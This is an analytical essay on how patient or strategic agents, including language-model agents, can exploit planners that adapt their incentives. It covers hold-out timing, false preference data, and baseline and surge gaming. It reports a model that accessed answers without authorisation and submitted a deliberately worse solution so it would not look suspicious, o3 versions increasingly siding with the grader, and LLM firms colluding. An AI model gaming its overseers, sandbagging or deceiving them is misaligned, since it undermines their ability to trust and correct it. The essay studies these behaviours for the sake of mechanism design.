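| First round of compliance | Bonus | Compliant rounds | Agent's net gain | Planner pays |
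|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (myopic agent) | 1.5 | 17 | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 13 | 32.5 | 45.5 |
| 12 (strategic agent) | 5.5 | 9 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

The strategic agent gains almost five times as much as the myopic one, and the planner pays nearly twice as much for about half the compliance. A planner that can collect fees might recover the extra payment, which is only a transfer, but it cannot recover the eight lost rounds of compliance. If each compliant act adds 2 to social welfare, as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group loses 16 in welfare.

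If the planner caps the bonus at 1.5, complying from round 4 still earns the agent 8.5, but waiting until round 5 earns it only 8, so the strategic agent behaves exactly like the myopic one. The cap works this well because it is the first offer above the agent's cost. An agent with a cost of 2 would never comply. An agent with a cost of 0.2 would still hold out until round 4. If it were myopic, it would accept 0.5 in round 2 and gain 5.7, but by waiting for 1.5 it gains 22.1, and the planner pays 25.5 instead of 9.5.

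This planner's rule is fairly reasonable, since raising an offer until somebody takes it is an obvious way to find an unknown price. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) proposes a method for a planner that learns what to offer, and acknowledges in its conclusion that an agent could reject offers on purpose to get better ones.

The usual measure of regret is misleading for a strategic agent because it holds the planner's past offers fixed. Complying in every round would have earned the agent 57 at the bonuses the planner actually offered, so its regret is 16.5. But if it had complied from the start, the planner would never have raised the bonus above 0, and the agent would have lost 20. The myopic agent has no regret, yet it earns far less than the strategic agent.

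A planner that assumes its agents are no-regret learners therefore assumes that no single agent will hold out for long. Several agents together can still resist, like the two in the earlier proof that a fixed fund isn't enough. Neither of them has much regret, because neither could do better by abandoning the worse equilibrium on its own. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* uses a similar construction for the hunt with many hunters. The hunters all choose the hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the current payments, and otherwise play any other equilibrium. Their regret is never positive, yet with n hunters and no single payment above n/4, the planner's payments plus the shortfall in welfare total at least 1/(4(n + 1)) per round.

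These proofs show that agents with low regret can hold out, but not that they profit from doing so. The agents spend most rounds at an equilibrium that is bad for them too. The hunters respond only to the current round's payments and don't look ahead. So a planner can lose money to stubborn agents much as it does to strategic ones.

### Hiding a low cost

Economists studied a related problem in centrally planned economies. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985), a planner revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing how much it produced. Producing a lot reveals that the firm can do so and leads to a more demanding scheme next time, so the firm underproduces, which is known as the ratchet effect. The paper assumes that the planner can't commit in advance to a procedure for revising the scheme. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*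 (Tirole and Laffont, 1988) studies a two-period version in which the agent knows more about its own ability than the party paying it.

The planner has trouble learning an agent's true cost of complying because a low-cost agent can gain by hiding it. Suppose the cost is either 0.2 or 1, and there are two rounds. The planner wants to learn the cost in round 1 and then pay no more than necessary in round 2. If the agent accepts a bonus below 1 in round 1, the planner concludes that its cost is 0.2 and offers 0.2 in round 2, so the agent gains nothing in that round. If the agent refuses, the planner offers 1, and a low-cost agent gains 0.8.

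The low-cost agent will therefore accept in round 1 only if the bonus is at least 1, which covers its cost and the 0.8 it could have gained by refusing. But an agent with a cost of 1 would also accept that bonus, so the planner learns nothing. The problem grows with more rounds. With ten later rounds instead of one, the low-cost agent would need a bonus of 8.2 to accept in round 1, and a high-cost agent would accept that too.

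### What it costs to imitate someone else

In the example, the low-cost agent has to refuse only once to pass for a high-cost one. If the planner watches for longer, the agent has to keep acting like a high-cost one. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, argue that earlier research overlooked this burden. In much of it, the agent could simply report a false profile, which the planner believed at once.

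Suppose a cyclist values a trip by bike 0.5 more than the same trip by car. The planner pays a bonus of 0.9 per bike trip to people it takes for drivers and nothing to people it takes for cyclists. If the cyclist could get the bonus just by claiming to be a driver, they would gain 0.9 on every trip. But suppose the planner judges people by their past choices, and real drivers cycle on 20% of trips without the bonus and 50% with it. To convince the planner, the cyclist must first cycle on only 20% of trips, which yields an average of 0.1 per trip instead of the 0.5 an honest cyclist gets. Once the bonus starts, the cyclist gets 1.4 per bike trip but must keep imitating a driver by cycling on only half of trips, for an average of 0.7. This is 0.2 more than an honest cyclist gets, so it takes two of these trips to recover the 0.4 lost on each earlier one.

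Araldo and colleagues split the advantage of imitation in the same way, into a gain from better incentives and a cost of acting against one's own preferences. In round t, the gain is at most

R × √((t − 1) × I/2)

Here R is the difference in the imitator's expected reward between the most and the least generous incentive. I measures how much a single choice can reveal about which of the two profiles the planner is facing. If imitation costs at least C per round, it can't pay in any round for which

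t < 1 + (2/I) × (C/R)²

When C is half of R and I is 0.05, this rules out a gain from imitation in the first ten rounds. After that, imitation might or might not produce a gain.

The bound on the gain is tighter when profiles are hard to tell apart, so Araldo and colleagues conclude that a planner's uncertainty can protect it. This holds for the gain, but an agent also gives up little by imitating a similar profile. If the difference between two profiles' choice probabilities halves, I falls to about a quarter and C falls to half. The two changes cancel, so the safe period stays about as long as before.

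Simulations based on travel choices in London used three traveller profiles, which favoured cycling, public transport and driving. The planner's incentives for them were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. When the planner had to learn profiles from choices, honest cyclists did better than those who imitated another profile. The imitators did better when the planner accepted a profile immediately.

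This result may not extend to all agents. The model assumes that an imitator keeps the same false profile throughout, and it excludes agents that plan over many rounds, on the grounds that people rarely calculate that far ahead. A software agent could easily plan its imitation over many rounds. In the cycling example, it could imitate a driver until the planner pays the bonus, then cycle on every trip and collect 1.4 each time until the planner notices.

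### Feeding the planner false data

When a planner estimates preferences from responses, an agent can use a subtler form of imitation, distorting the estimate instead of claiming a whole new identity. The design by Vasileiou and colleagues is vulnerable to this because it calculates subsidies from agents' responses to random test payments. If the agent with cost x + 0.5x² responds honestly to a subsidy of 1.5 per unit, it chooses 0.5 and gains 0.125.

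Suppose the agent always responds as if its cost were 2x + 0.5x². The planner then calculates that it must pay 2.5 per unit, and the agent gains 0.625 for the same behaviour. The agent loses 0.5 in each test round, because it chooses one unit less than would be best for it, but in each ordinary round it gains 0.5 more than it would by responding truthfully. It therefore comes out ahead once ordinary rounds outnumber test rounds, and the design makes tests rarer over time. Checking the responses for inconsistencies wouldn't reveal the deception, since an agent that really had this cost would respond the same way.

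Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, analyse how much harm such behaviour can do. Their planner estimates an agent's type, a number that only the agent knows, from noisy observations of its actions. In one version of the game, an agent of type 1 would like the planner to think it is type 3. Apart from noise, its cost per round is

(13/9)m² + (1/13)(z − 3)²

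where z is the planner's estimate and m is how far the agent departs from its best immediate response. The first term is the price of deception and the second is the reason for it.

An honest agent whose type the planner estimates correctly has a cost of 4/13, or about 0.31. If the planner averages its observations, the formulas imply that the agent does best to exaggerate modestly and pose as type 1.4, which lowers its cost to about 0.25. Posing as type 1.8 gives it the same cost as honesty, and posing as any higher type gives it a higher cost.

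Even modest exaggeration can cause the planner lasting losses if the agent keeps it up. Güçlü and colleagues assume a budget that limits the agent's total squared departure from its best responses. Without manipulation, the planner's regret, meaning its total extra loss from not knowing the agent's type, can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. With manipulation, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the budget, up to a level proportional to the number of rounds. An agent that exaggerates by the same amount in every round uses a budget proportional to the number of rounds, so in the worst case the planner's average regret per round doesn't shrink to zero.

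No method of estimation avoids this, because a planner that learns every type accurately will also learn the type an agent pretends to have. The proof supposes that a planner has low regret for two nearby types. An agent of one type can then imitate the other by adding a constant to its actions, and the planner's accuracy guarantees that the imitation succeeds. But the proof fixes the formula that turns estimates into incentives, and a planner free to change that formula might do better. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, had already found that a planner facing a myopic agent can overcome its lack of information by exploring first and then committing to a policy, but that the outcome is less clear when the agent isn't myopic.

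Manipulation can occasionally help the planner. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which a crude estimation method puts a type-1 agent at 0.46 on average. The agent wants a higher estimate, so its manipulation brings the planner's estimate closer to the truth. However, a small manipulation budget lowered the planner's regret by only about 0.3%, and a larger one raised it by about 6%.

### Misleading one's own agent

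An owner can do the anticipating instead of the agent, using an agent that never looks ahead. In the 20-round example, if the owner tells a myopic agent that compliance costs 5, the agent refuses every bonus up to 5, accepts 5.5 in round 12 and earns its owner the full 40.5. By the rewards it was given, the agent has no regret and has responded honestly to each offer.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this kind of misreporting among users whose no-regret agents play against one another. They point out that these agents have no "theory of mind", in the sense that an agent never rewards or punishes another to influence it. A user can make up for this by giving their agent false preferences.

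In their first example, a user's agent chooses between the top and bottom rows of a table, and its partner between the left and right columns. These are the user's true rewards:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row is better for the user whatever the partner does. The partner does best by playing the left column against the bottom row and the right column against the top. If the user is truthful, the agents settle on bottom-left, and the user gets 2. If the user instead tells its agent that top-left is worth 5 rather than 1, the agent plays the top row half the time, the partner's agent responds by playing the right column three-quarters of the time, and the user's true average reward rises to 3. With larger lies, that average approaches 3.5.

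Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such an incentive exists whenever one player has an action that is always best but could do better by committing to a different one, provided the user can misreport enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because the partner defects whatever the first agent commits to. An adaptive planner changes that by making future rewards depend on present refusals.

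Misreporting can also backfire when everyone does it. In another of their examples, two firms decide how much to produce, each at a cost of 1/2 per unit. If both are truthful, each earns 1/36. If only one firm tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent cuts back, and the first firm earns 1/32. But if both misreport, they end up each claiming a cost of 2/5 and earning only 1/50.

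### When the planner exploits the agents

Agents that don't look ahead are easy to govern, but the planner can also exploit them. One simple way to try this is to pay generously at first and then stop. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far. The planner pays it 3 per round for cooperating over 1,000 rounds, which puts cooperation ahead by 2,000. When the payments stop, defection catches up by 1 per round, so the agent cooperates for another 2,000 rounds unpaid.

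But the planner has gained nothing by this. It paid 3,000 for 3,000 rounds of cooperation, or 1 per round, which is what a steady bonus would have cost. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A player facing a no-regret learner with only two actions can't do better in the long run than by announcing a policy and letting the learner choose its best response.

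With three actions, the trick can work against mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose past average reward is clearly worse than the best one's. Multiplicative weights is one such learner. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains the result with a game in which the planner itself chooses between two actions, up and down. The learner's rewards, with one of the numbers filled in, are as follows.

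| Planner's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The planner gets 0 if the learner chooses left and −2 if it chooses middle. If the learner chooses right, the planner gets −2 by playing up and 2 by playing down. The planner could get at most 0 per round by announcing a fixed policy.

Instead, the planner plays up for 1,000 rounds and then down for 1,000. The learner starts with left, which builds a lead of 100. That lead disappears 100 rounds after the switch, and the learner moves to right. Middle is now the best action, but its total is still very negative from the first half and recovers only at the very end. The planner therefore collects 2 in each of the last 900 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

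The learner ends with a total of 0 and no regret, since no single action would have earned more over all 2,000 rounds. Yet it could have earned 1,000 in the second half by switching to middle when the planner switched to down. This mistake shows up in swap regret, a stricter measure that compares what the learner earned in the rounds where it chose a given action with what another action would have earned in those rounds. In the 900 rounds where the learner chose right, middle would have earned 900.

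Hartline proves that a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero can't be exploited this way in one-step games without private information. Other games require stronger guarantees. Planners that pay agents or give them information can also exploit learners. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2025) find that such planners can sometimes do significantly better against mean-based learners than against agents that always respond optimally. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines agents that favour actions they haven't tried often enough to judge. A planner that can see such an agent's records may be able to shape those records first and then change its own behaviour.

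An owner who fears this treatment has a reason to use an agent that looks ahead, and such an agent may also be able to exploit an honest planner.

### Which agents can exploit a planner

An agent must be patient to exploit the planner, because the losses come before the gains. In the 20-round example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 holds out until round 10 and accepts 4.5, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 complies in round 4, as a myopic agent does.

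The agent must also be able to move the planner's estimate. Suppose 100 agents are each offered the same bonus, which rises by 0.5 times the share of agents that refused. An agent that refuses alone in round 4 loses 0.5 and raises the bonus by only 0.005, which is worth 0.08 to it over the remaining 16 rounds. All 100 agents together would gain 8 from its refusal, so holding out is itself a social dilemma, which protects the planner in this case. The protection fails if one owner controls enough agents. An owner of seven would lose 3.5 by having them all refuse in round 4 and gain about 3.9.

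A planner that never revises its bonuses avoids this danger. Oesterle's alternative to bonuses is to restrict the agents' actions in reaction to what they do, but this doesn't by itself solve the problem. An agent that knows which behaviour leads to a restriction could avoid that behaviour, or provoke a restriction that hurts its rivals more than itself.

Finally, the agent needs some idea of how the planner reacts. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them, but an agent can hold out with much less. It only has to notice that refusals bring better offers, and it loses little by testing this. An agent that didn't know about the cap of 1.5 would refuse in round 4, see the same offer in round 5 and comply, having lost 0.5.

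The gradient and no-regret learners in most of the theory don't meet these conditions because they don't look ahead. This limitation comes from how researchers set up the learning problem, and a small change to the setup removes it. If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes the current bonus and each training episode covers all 20 rounds, the planner's rule is part of the agent's environment. With a discount factor near 1 and enough episodes, the agent can learn by trial and error to wait until round 12, without an explicit model of the planner.

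An agent gets no such practice if the planner runs its scheme only once. But an owner who knows the rule can simulate it, or calculate which false cost to give a simpler agent. Agents built on current language models may not need practice either, since they can read a published rule and work out the best round to comply with a few lines of arithmetic. A planner therefore has little reason to count on agents with outside owners being short-sighted. It is better protected by the fact that a single agent may have little influence on a shared bonus, and that an agent loses something in every round by pretending to be someone else.

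## Exploitation observed in simulations and in practice

Oesterle argues that agents who foresee a planner's policy can exploit it, but does not test this experimentally. Other researchers have reported many cases in which agents got more out of an incentive scheme than its designers intended. Some of these agents anticipated how their behaviour would change later payments, while others found a loophole in a fixed rule or tampered with the payments themselves. Only anticipation counts as exploitation here, and one can check for it by asking whether the agents would still have gained from their behaviour if the planner had frozen its bonuses and sanctions.

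### Workers who time their income

The best-known simulation is the tax economy in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), later used to test MetaGrad. The tax planner and the workers learn at the same time, all by reinforcement learning. Each episode covers ten tax years. The planner sets the rates at the start of each year and collects the tax at the end. It sees what each worker earned the year before but not how skilled the worker is.

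Training both levels together is unstable because every change in taxes changes what the workers should do. A worker that meets high taxes before it has learned to earn anything may learn to do nothing. To avoid this, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021, the preprint of the same paper) first trained the workers without taxes and gradually raised the cost of labour. They then introduced taxes, initially capped at 10%, and made the planner set them almost at random, so that the workers learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise its own. This second phase lasted a billion steps.

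The main comparison was with the Saez tax, a formula from economics that derives the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how much less people work when taxes rise. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the learned taxes matched it. In the full economy with four workers, they beat it by over 8% on a sum of utilities weighted towards low earners, and by over 12% on total income multiplied by equality. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. One reason is that the formula leaves out trade between workers. When the planner raised the rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less stone and wood, so the workers who sold them earned less, although their own tax rate hadn't changed.

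High earners also learned to pay less tax by varying their income from year to year. This worked because the learned schedule, on average, had its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates between 160 and 510. If the rate were 50% in the 39–160 range and 10% everywhere else, a worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay about 129 in total. The same worker would pay about 80 by earning 320 in one year and nothing in the next, because half of the income would be taxed at the low rate above 160.

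| Tax rates | 160 coins in each year | 320 coins in one year, none in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% between 39 and 160 coins, 10% elsewhere | 129 | 80 |
| 10% up to 160 coins, 50% above | 32 | 96 |

With rates that rise with income, as in the second row, bunching triples the tax bill. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that workers didn't vary their income this way under a version of the US federal schedule. Bunching was also unusually easy in this economy because each unit of labour lowered the workers' utility by the same amount, however much they had already done. Doing two years' work in one year therefore lowered their utility no more than spreading it over both.

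The workers had found a loophole. They would have gained just as much if the planner had frozen its rates, so they didn't need to anticipate revisions. They also weren't evading tax, because the simulation gave them no way to hide income. The planner could have closed the loophole by choosing rates that rose with income. It learned its rates alongside these workers and kept the low rate on high incomes, so the gaming presumably reduced welfare less than rising rates would have.

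The setup did leave room for real exploitation. The planner could respond each year to the previous year's incomes, and with only four workers, each had a large effect on what it observed. The workers' discount factor was 0.998 per step, so a reward a full tax year away still counted for 82% of its value. A worker might therefore have learned to earn less in one year to get lower rates in the next. But the published comparison can't distinguish this from bunching, because it compares each worker's tax bill with the bill for a steady income.

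*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers being limited to the actions the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can also move abroad or stop reporting income, and neither response is part of the planner's training in this economy.

### Distorting the payments

Some schemes have no outside planner, and the agents give incentives to one another. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated robots of this kind in Escape Room and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One robot distorts the incentives it exchanges with the others, or chooses its own actions to steer them. Depending on the method, this raised the manipulator's own reward or made the group fail more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended *PIMbot* with a controller that adjusts the mix of methods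 as the robots learn, and also ran the system on a small computer built for robots.

This attack exploits the channel through which the robots send each other incentives. It works because the other robots accept any incentives they receive, and it would work just as well if the scheme never changed. The researchers designed the manipulation themselves, so the experiments show what such a robot could do to its partners, but not whether a robot would learn to do it unprompted. A planner that issues all incentives itself avoids this weakness, provided that agents can't forge the incentives or the records it bases them on.

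### Language models that face taxes and fines

Since 2025, several teams have put agents built from language models under taxes, fines or other sanctions.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, repeated the tax experiment with 100 workers and a planner that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each worker has a short biography and chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of past results and proposes changes to the tax rates. Neither side's model is retrained, and all the learning happens through the text in their prompts. With tax years of 8 steps, welfare reached 62% of the best achievable level. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and longer years brought no further gain. After a change in rates, workers took about 120 steps to settle, so a planner that revised its taxes sooner was judging them by behaviour that was still changing. (The runs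 with short years were also much shorter overall, which may account for part of the difference.)

These workers had little chance to manipulate the planner. Their prompts included advice such as to work more because working less had lowered their utility. An agent that follows such advice adapts to this year's taxes without considering how its behavior affects next year's.

Fines had a large effect in an experiment on competing firms. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two language-model firms sell the same two products over many rounds. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms' total output of it rose. Such firms often divide the market without being told to, with each dominating one product. The researchers compared three conditions with 90 runs each: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms'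 prompts, and a published scheme of sanctions. In the third condition, a program checked the market for signs of division and responded with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally with suspension.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
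| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban alone barely reduced collusion, and firms run by one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more under the ban than without it. The sanctions reduced collusion for all six combinations of models, but the program had to use them often. It imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

The larger fines can deter a firm even when the program catches it less often. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 100 to 120. A fine of 35% of that profit takes 42, so it deters the firm only if the program catches it in almost half of the rounds. A fine of 100% takes 120, so catching the firm in one round out of six is enough.

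The result is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because the collusion score is based on the same two quantities the program monitors: how concentrated each market is and how far each firm specialises. If the firms had learned to stay just below the program's thresholds while still holding back output, this would have registered as success in the score. Profit is a partial check, and it fell by 16%, but some of that fall is due to the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues themselves warn that agents may game fixed thresholds, which would be another loophole, since the rules were public and stayed the same throughout each run.

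A planner often can't observe the behaviour it wants to penalise. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language models write product listings and compete for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases, even when told to be honest. The platform never learns which claims are false. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, so it ignores complaints up to a rate of about 7.5% and lowers a seller's rating in proportion to any excess. For the same excess, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with the highest rating as for one with the lowest, because buyers check trusted sellers less and so complain less often about each lie.

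The merchants lied freely when lying carried no penalty and much less when it reduced their sales. But this restraint depended on modifying the merchants so that each fall in a merchant's rating triggered a note asking it to reconsider what might have caused the fall. Stating the rating rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction. These merchants were reacting to losses they had already suffered rather than foreseeing the platform's response. Yang and colleagues report that their rule withstands sellers' attempts to exploit its allowance for mistaken complaints by lying just a little.

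### Agents that ignore or avoid sanctions

Some language-model agents hardly respond to sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society. In one study, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept breaking the rules. Across all sanctioned agents, the median time to the next offence was one hour of game time. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more of that conflict. In the earlier threshold c/w, Anchor's w was close to zero or even negative, so larger sanctions of the same kind would have made little difference.

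People and models differ in a similar way when group members can punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and get back 0.4 tokens for every token anyone contributes. Allowing punishment raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, while contributions by language models of various sizes fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

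Agents can avoid sanctions if they are free to join a group without them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven copies of a model choose in each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, chose that group only 28% of the time and contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. Both models date from 2024, and the prompts gave them no explicit goal, so the results are weak evidence about current models instructed to earn as much as possible. They do show that when agents can easily opt out of a scheme, those that most need governing may do so.

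None of these agents manipulated a planner, and most of the experiments gave them no opportunity to, because either the rules were fixed or the sanctions came from other players. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests a payer that does learn. Over 3,000 episodes, the payer tries offering a language-model agent 21 shares of the proceeds for solving mathematics problems, and it ends up close to the share that theory recommends. But the researchers froze the agent before the payer started learning, so the agent couldn't change its behaviour to hold out for a better share. The result is therefore no evidence that the payer's method would work on an agent that could.

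### Acting on what the grader wants

A model that manipulates a planner must track who rewards it and for what. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to do this. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to follow the developers' intent. To tell the two apart, the team changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

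Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only with a certain editing tool, and made them promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

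| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The team also used harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. More training had therefore made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to anything they read about authorities. On some of the coding tasks, however, the trend was weak or uncertain.

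The grader in the documents has fixed preferences, and the model gains immediately by satisfying them, so its behavior is not yet manipulation of a planner that adapts. To manipulate a grader that learns, the model would have to accept a lower score now to change what earns a high score later, and the experiment has no later scores to influence.

Højmark and colleagues also mention an episode that comes closer. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score because of how its overseers would react, but it was trying to hide a violation of existing rules, not to get better terms in future.

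### Baselines and shortages in human schemes

The clearest examples of anticipation come from people and firms. Electricity markets sometimes pay large customers to use less power at busy times. The operator can't observe what a customer would have used without the payment, so it estimates this baseline from past use, and the customer can influence the estimate.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission pursued several such cases in New England. One concerned a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that normally generated much of its own electricity. According to the commission's investigators, the mill ran its generator below its usual level while the operator was measuring the baseline, and bought the missing power from the grid. It then returned to normal generation and collected payments for a reduction that had never taken place. Because the programme didn't update the baseline on days when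 it accepted a customer's offer, the mill could keep the inflated figure by making offers that were almost certain to be accepted. In a 2013 settlement, the company agreed to pay a penalty of 10 million dollars and give up about 2.8 million in profits.

Suppose a mill normally buys 10 megawatt-hours from the grid each hour. During the five eight-hour days that set its baseline, it turns down its own generator and buys 40 each hour, at an extra cost of 20 dollars per additional megawatt-hour, or 24,000 dollars in total. If the operator then pays 60 dollars per megawatt-hour for the apparent reduction of 30 megawatt-hours each hour, the mill earns 14,400 dollars a day and recovers its costs before the end of the second day. The mill would have had no reason to turn down its generator if the baseline had been frozen, so this is exploitation in the full sense.

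Ride-hailing drivers have used a similar method. The apps raise fares when there are few drivers for the number of passengers. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport near Washington were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed, then switching them on again once the fare had risen. With fixed fares, logging off would only have lost them passengers. One driver could hardly have moved the price, and each would have done best to stay online while the others logged off. The drivers overcame this by waiting in the same place and agreeing on when to log off.

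The third case is a loophole, although it looks similar. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn tradable credits for destroying such gases, and the credits could be worth far more than the destruction cost. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that every Russian project of this type increased its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits. Because the scheme paid for each tonne destroyed, the factories could gain by producing more waste gas, without first sacrificing anything or waiting for the rules to change.

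### From firms and drivers to software

The mill and the drivers only had to know how the planner calculated payments and accept a small loss first, and a language model could do both. Coordination may even be easier for software than it was for the drivers, because copies of one model with similar instructions may hold out at the same time without any agreement. An owner can also test the idea cheaply in simulation, while the mill had to pay for real electricity.

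The range of actions available to agents also affects how they can exploit a scheme. The workers in the AI Economist could only gather, trade and build, so the only weakness they could find was in the timing of income. The mill and the factories changed how they ran their plants, which the designers of the payments had apparently not allowed for. Agents that can use a computer freely are more like the factories in this respect.

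The mill stopped because it had money to lose and a regulator that could take it. This carries over less easily to Anchor, which had nothing that a sanction could usefully take away. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that courts, contracts and liability still work on the organisations that run the agents, and in another of its studies the cheater was a human operator. The human cases are a biased sample, since they became known only because somebody noticed them. They show that anticipation can succeed, but not how often people attempt it or how often it fails.

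Researchers could test directly whether learning agents exploit an adaptive planner by training software agents over the whole life of a planner that revises its payments, then freezing the payments to see whether the agents' behaviour changes. The AI Economist already has patient workers, yearly revisions and a planner that responds to income, so it would need only the comparison with frozen taxes. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so the case that learning agents will exploit such a planner still rests on theory and on evidence from human behaviour.

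## Ways to make a scheme harder to exploit

A planner can make a scheme harder to exploit by weakening the link between an agent's present behaviour and the rewards and penalties it faces later, or by making the agent give up more to keep up a pretence. Either way, the planner loses something, usually speed or information.

### Committing to fixed amounts

The simplest remedy is to announce the bonuses and penalties at the start and never change them. An agent that refuses a large enough bonus then only loses by refusing, however patient it is.

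The drawback of a fixed bonus is that the planner can't use what it learns. Suppose complying costs an agent either 0.2 or 1 per round, with equal probability, and is worth 2 to the planner. A fixed bonus of 1 gets every agent to comply and leaves the planner with 1 per round, although the low-cost agents receive five times what they need. A fixed bonus of 0.2 gets only the low-cost agents to comply and leaves the planner with an average of 0.9 per round. If compliance were worth less than 1.8, the lower bonus would be better for the planner, and the high-cost agents would never comply.

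The commitment also has to hold when the planner would rather break it. If the agent refuses an offer of 0.2, the planner would gain by raising the offer to 1. An agent that expects this will refuse 0.2 even if it covers the agent's cost. The planner therefore needs something that prevents it from changing its offer, such as a binding contract or a public program that it can't alter.

A planner that commits to a rule for revising the amounts can still be exploited. The planner in the 20-round hold-out example followed such a rule faithfully, and waiting was profitable because the planner was predictable. But a planner can safely tie its bonuses to things the agents can't influence, such as the weather or a general price index. This helps when conditions change, because fixed amounts would go out of date.

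Committing to a fixed rule does not close its loopholes. The refrigerant factories that produced extra waste gas were responding to a payment rule that stayed the same, and a rule that never changes gives agents more time to find its flaws.

### Reacting late

A planner that wants to keep learning can delay its reaction. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* analyses a planner that ignores the latest D rounds when it sets its terms. Suppose an agent's reward in each round lies between 0 and 1 and its discount factor is γ. Whatever it does now can affect its terms only from D rounds ahead, and everything it could earn from then on is worth at most

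γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount to mislead the planner. To keep the sacrifice below a chosen limit ε, the planner can set D to T_γ × ln(T_γ/ε), rounded up, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the agent looks. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Discount factor | T_γ | Sufficient delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 47 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 691 rounds |
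| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 9,211 rounds |

This limit doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't discount future rewards, which is a problem if software agents work for owners who expect to stay for years. The planner must also tolerate small errors, because the agent may still misrepresent itself when it loses less than ε by doing so.

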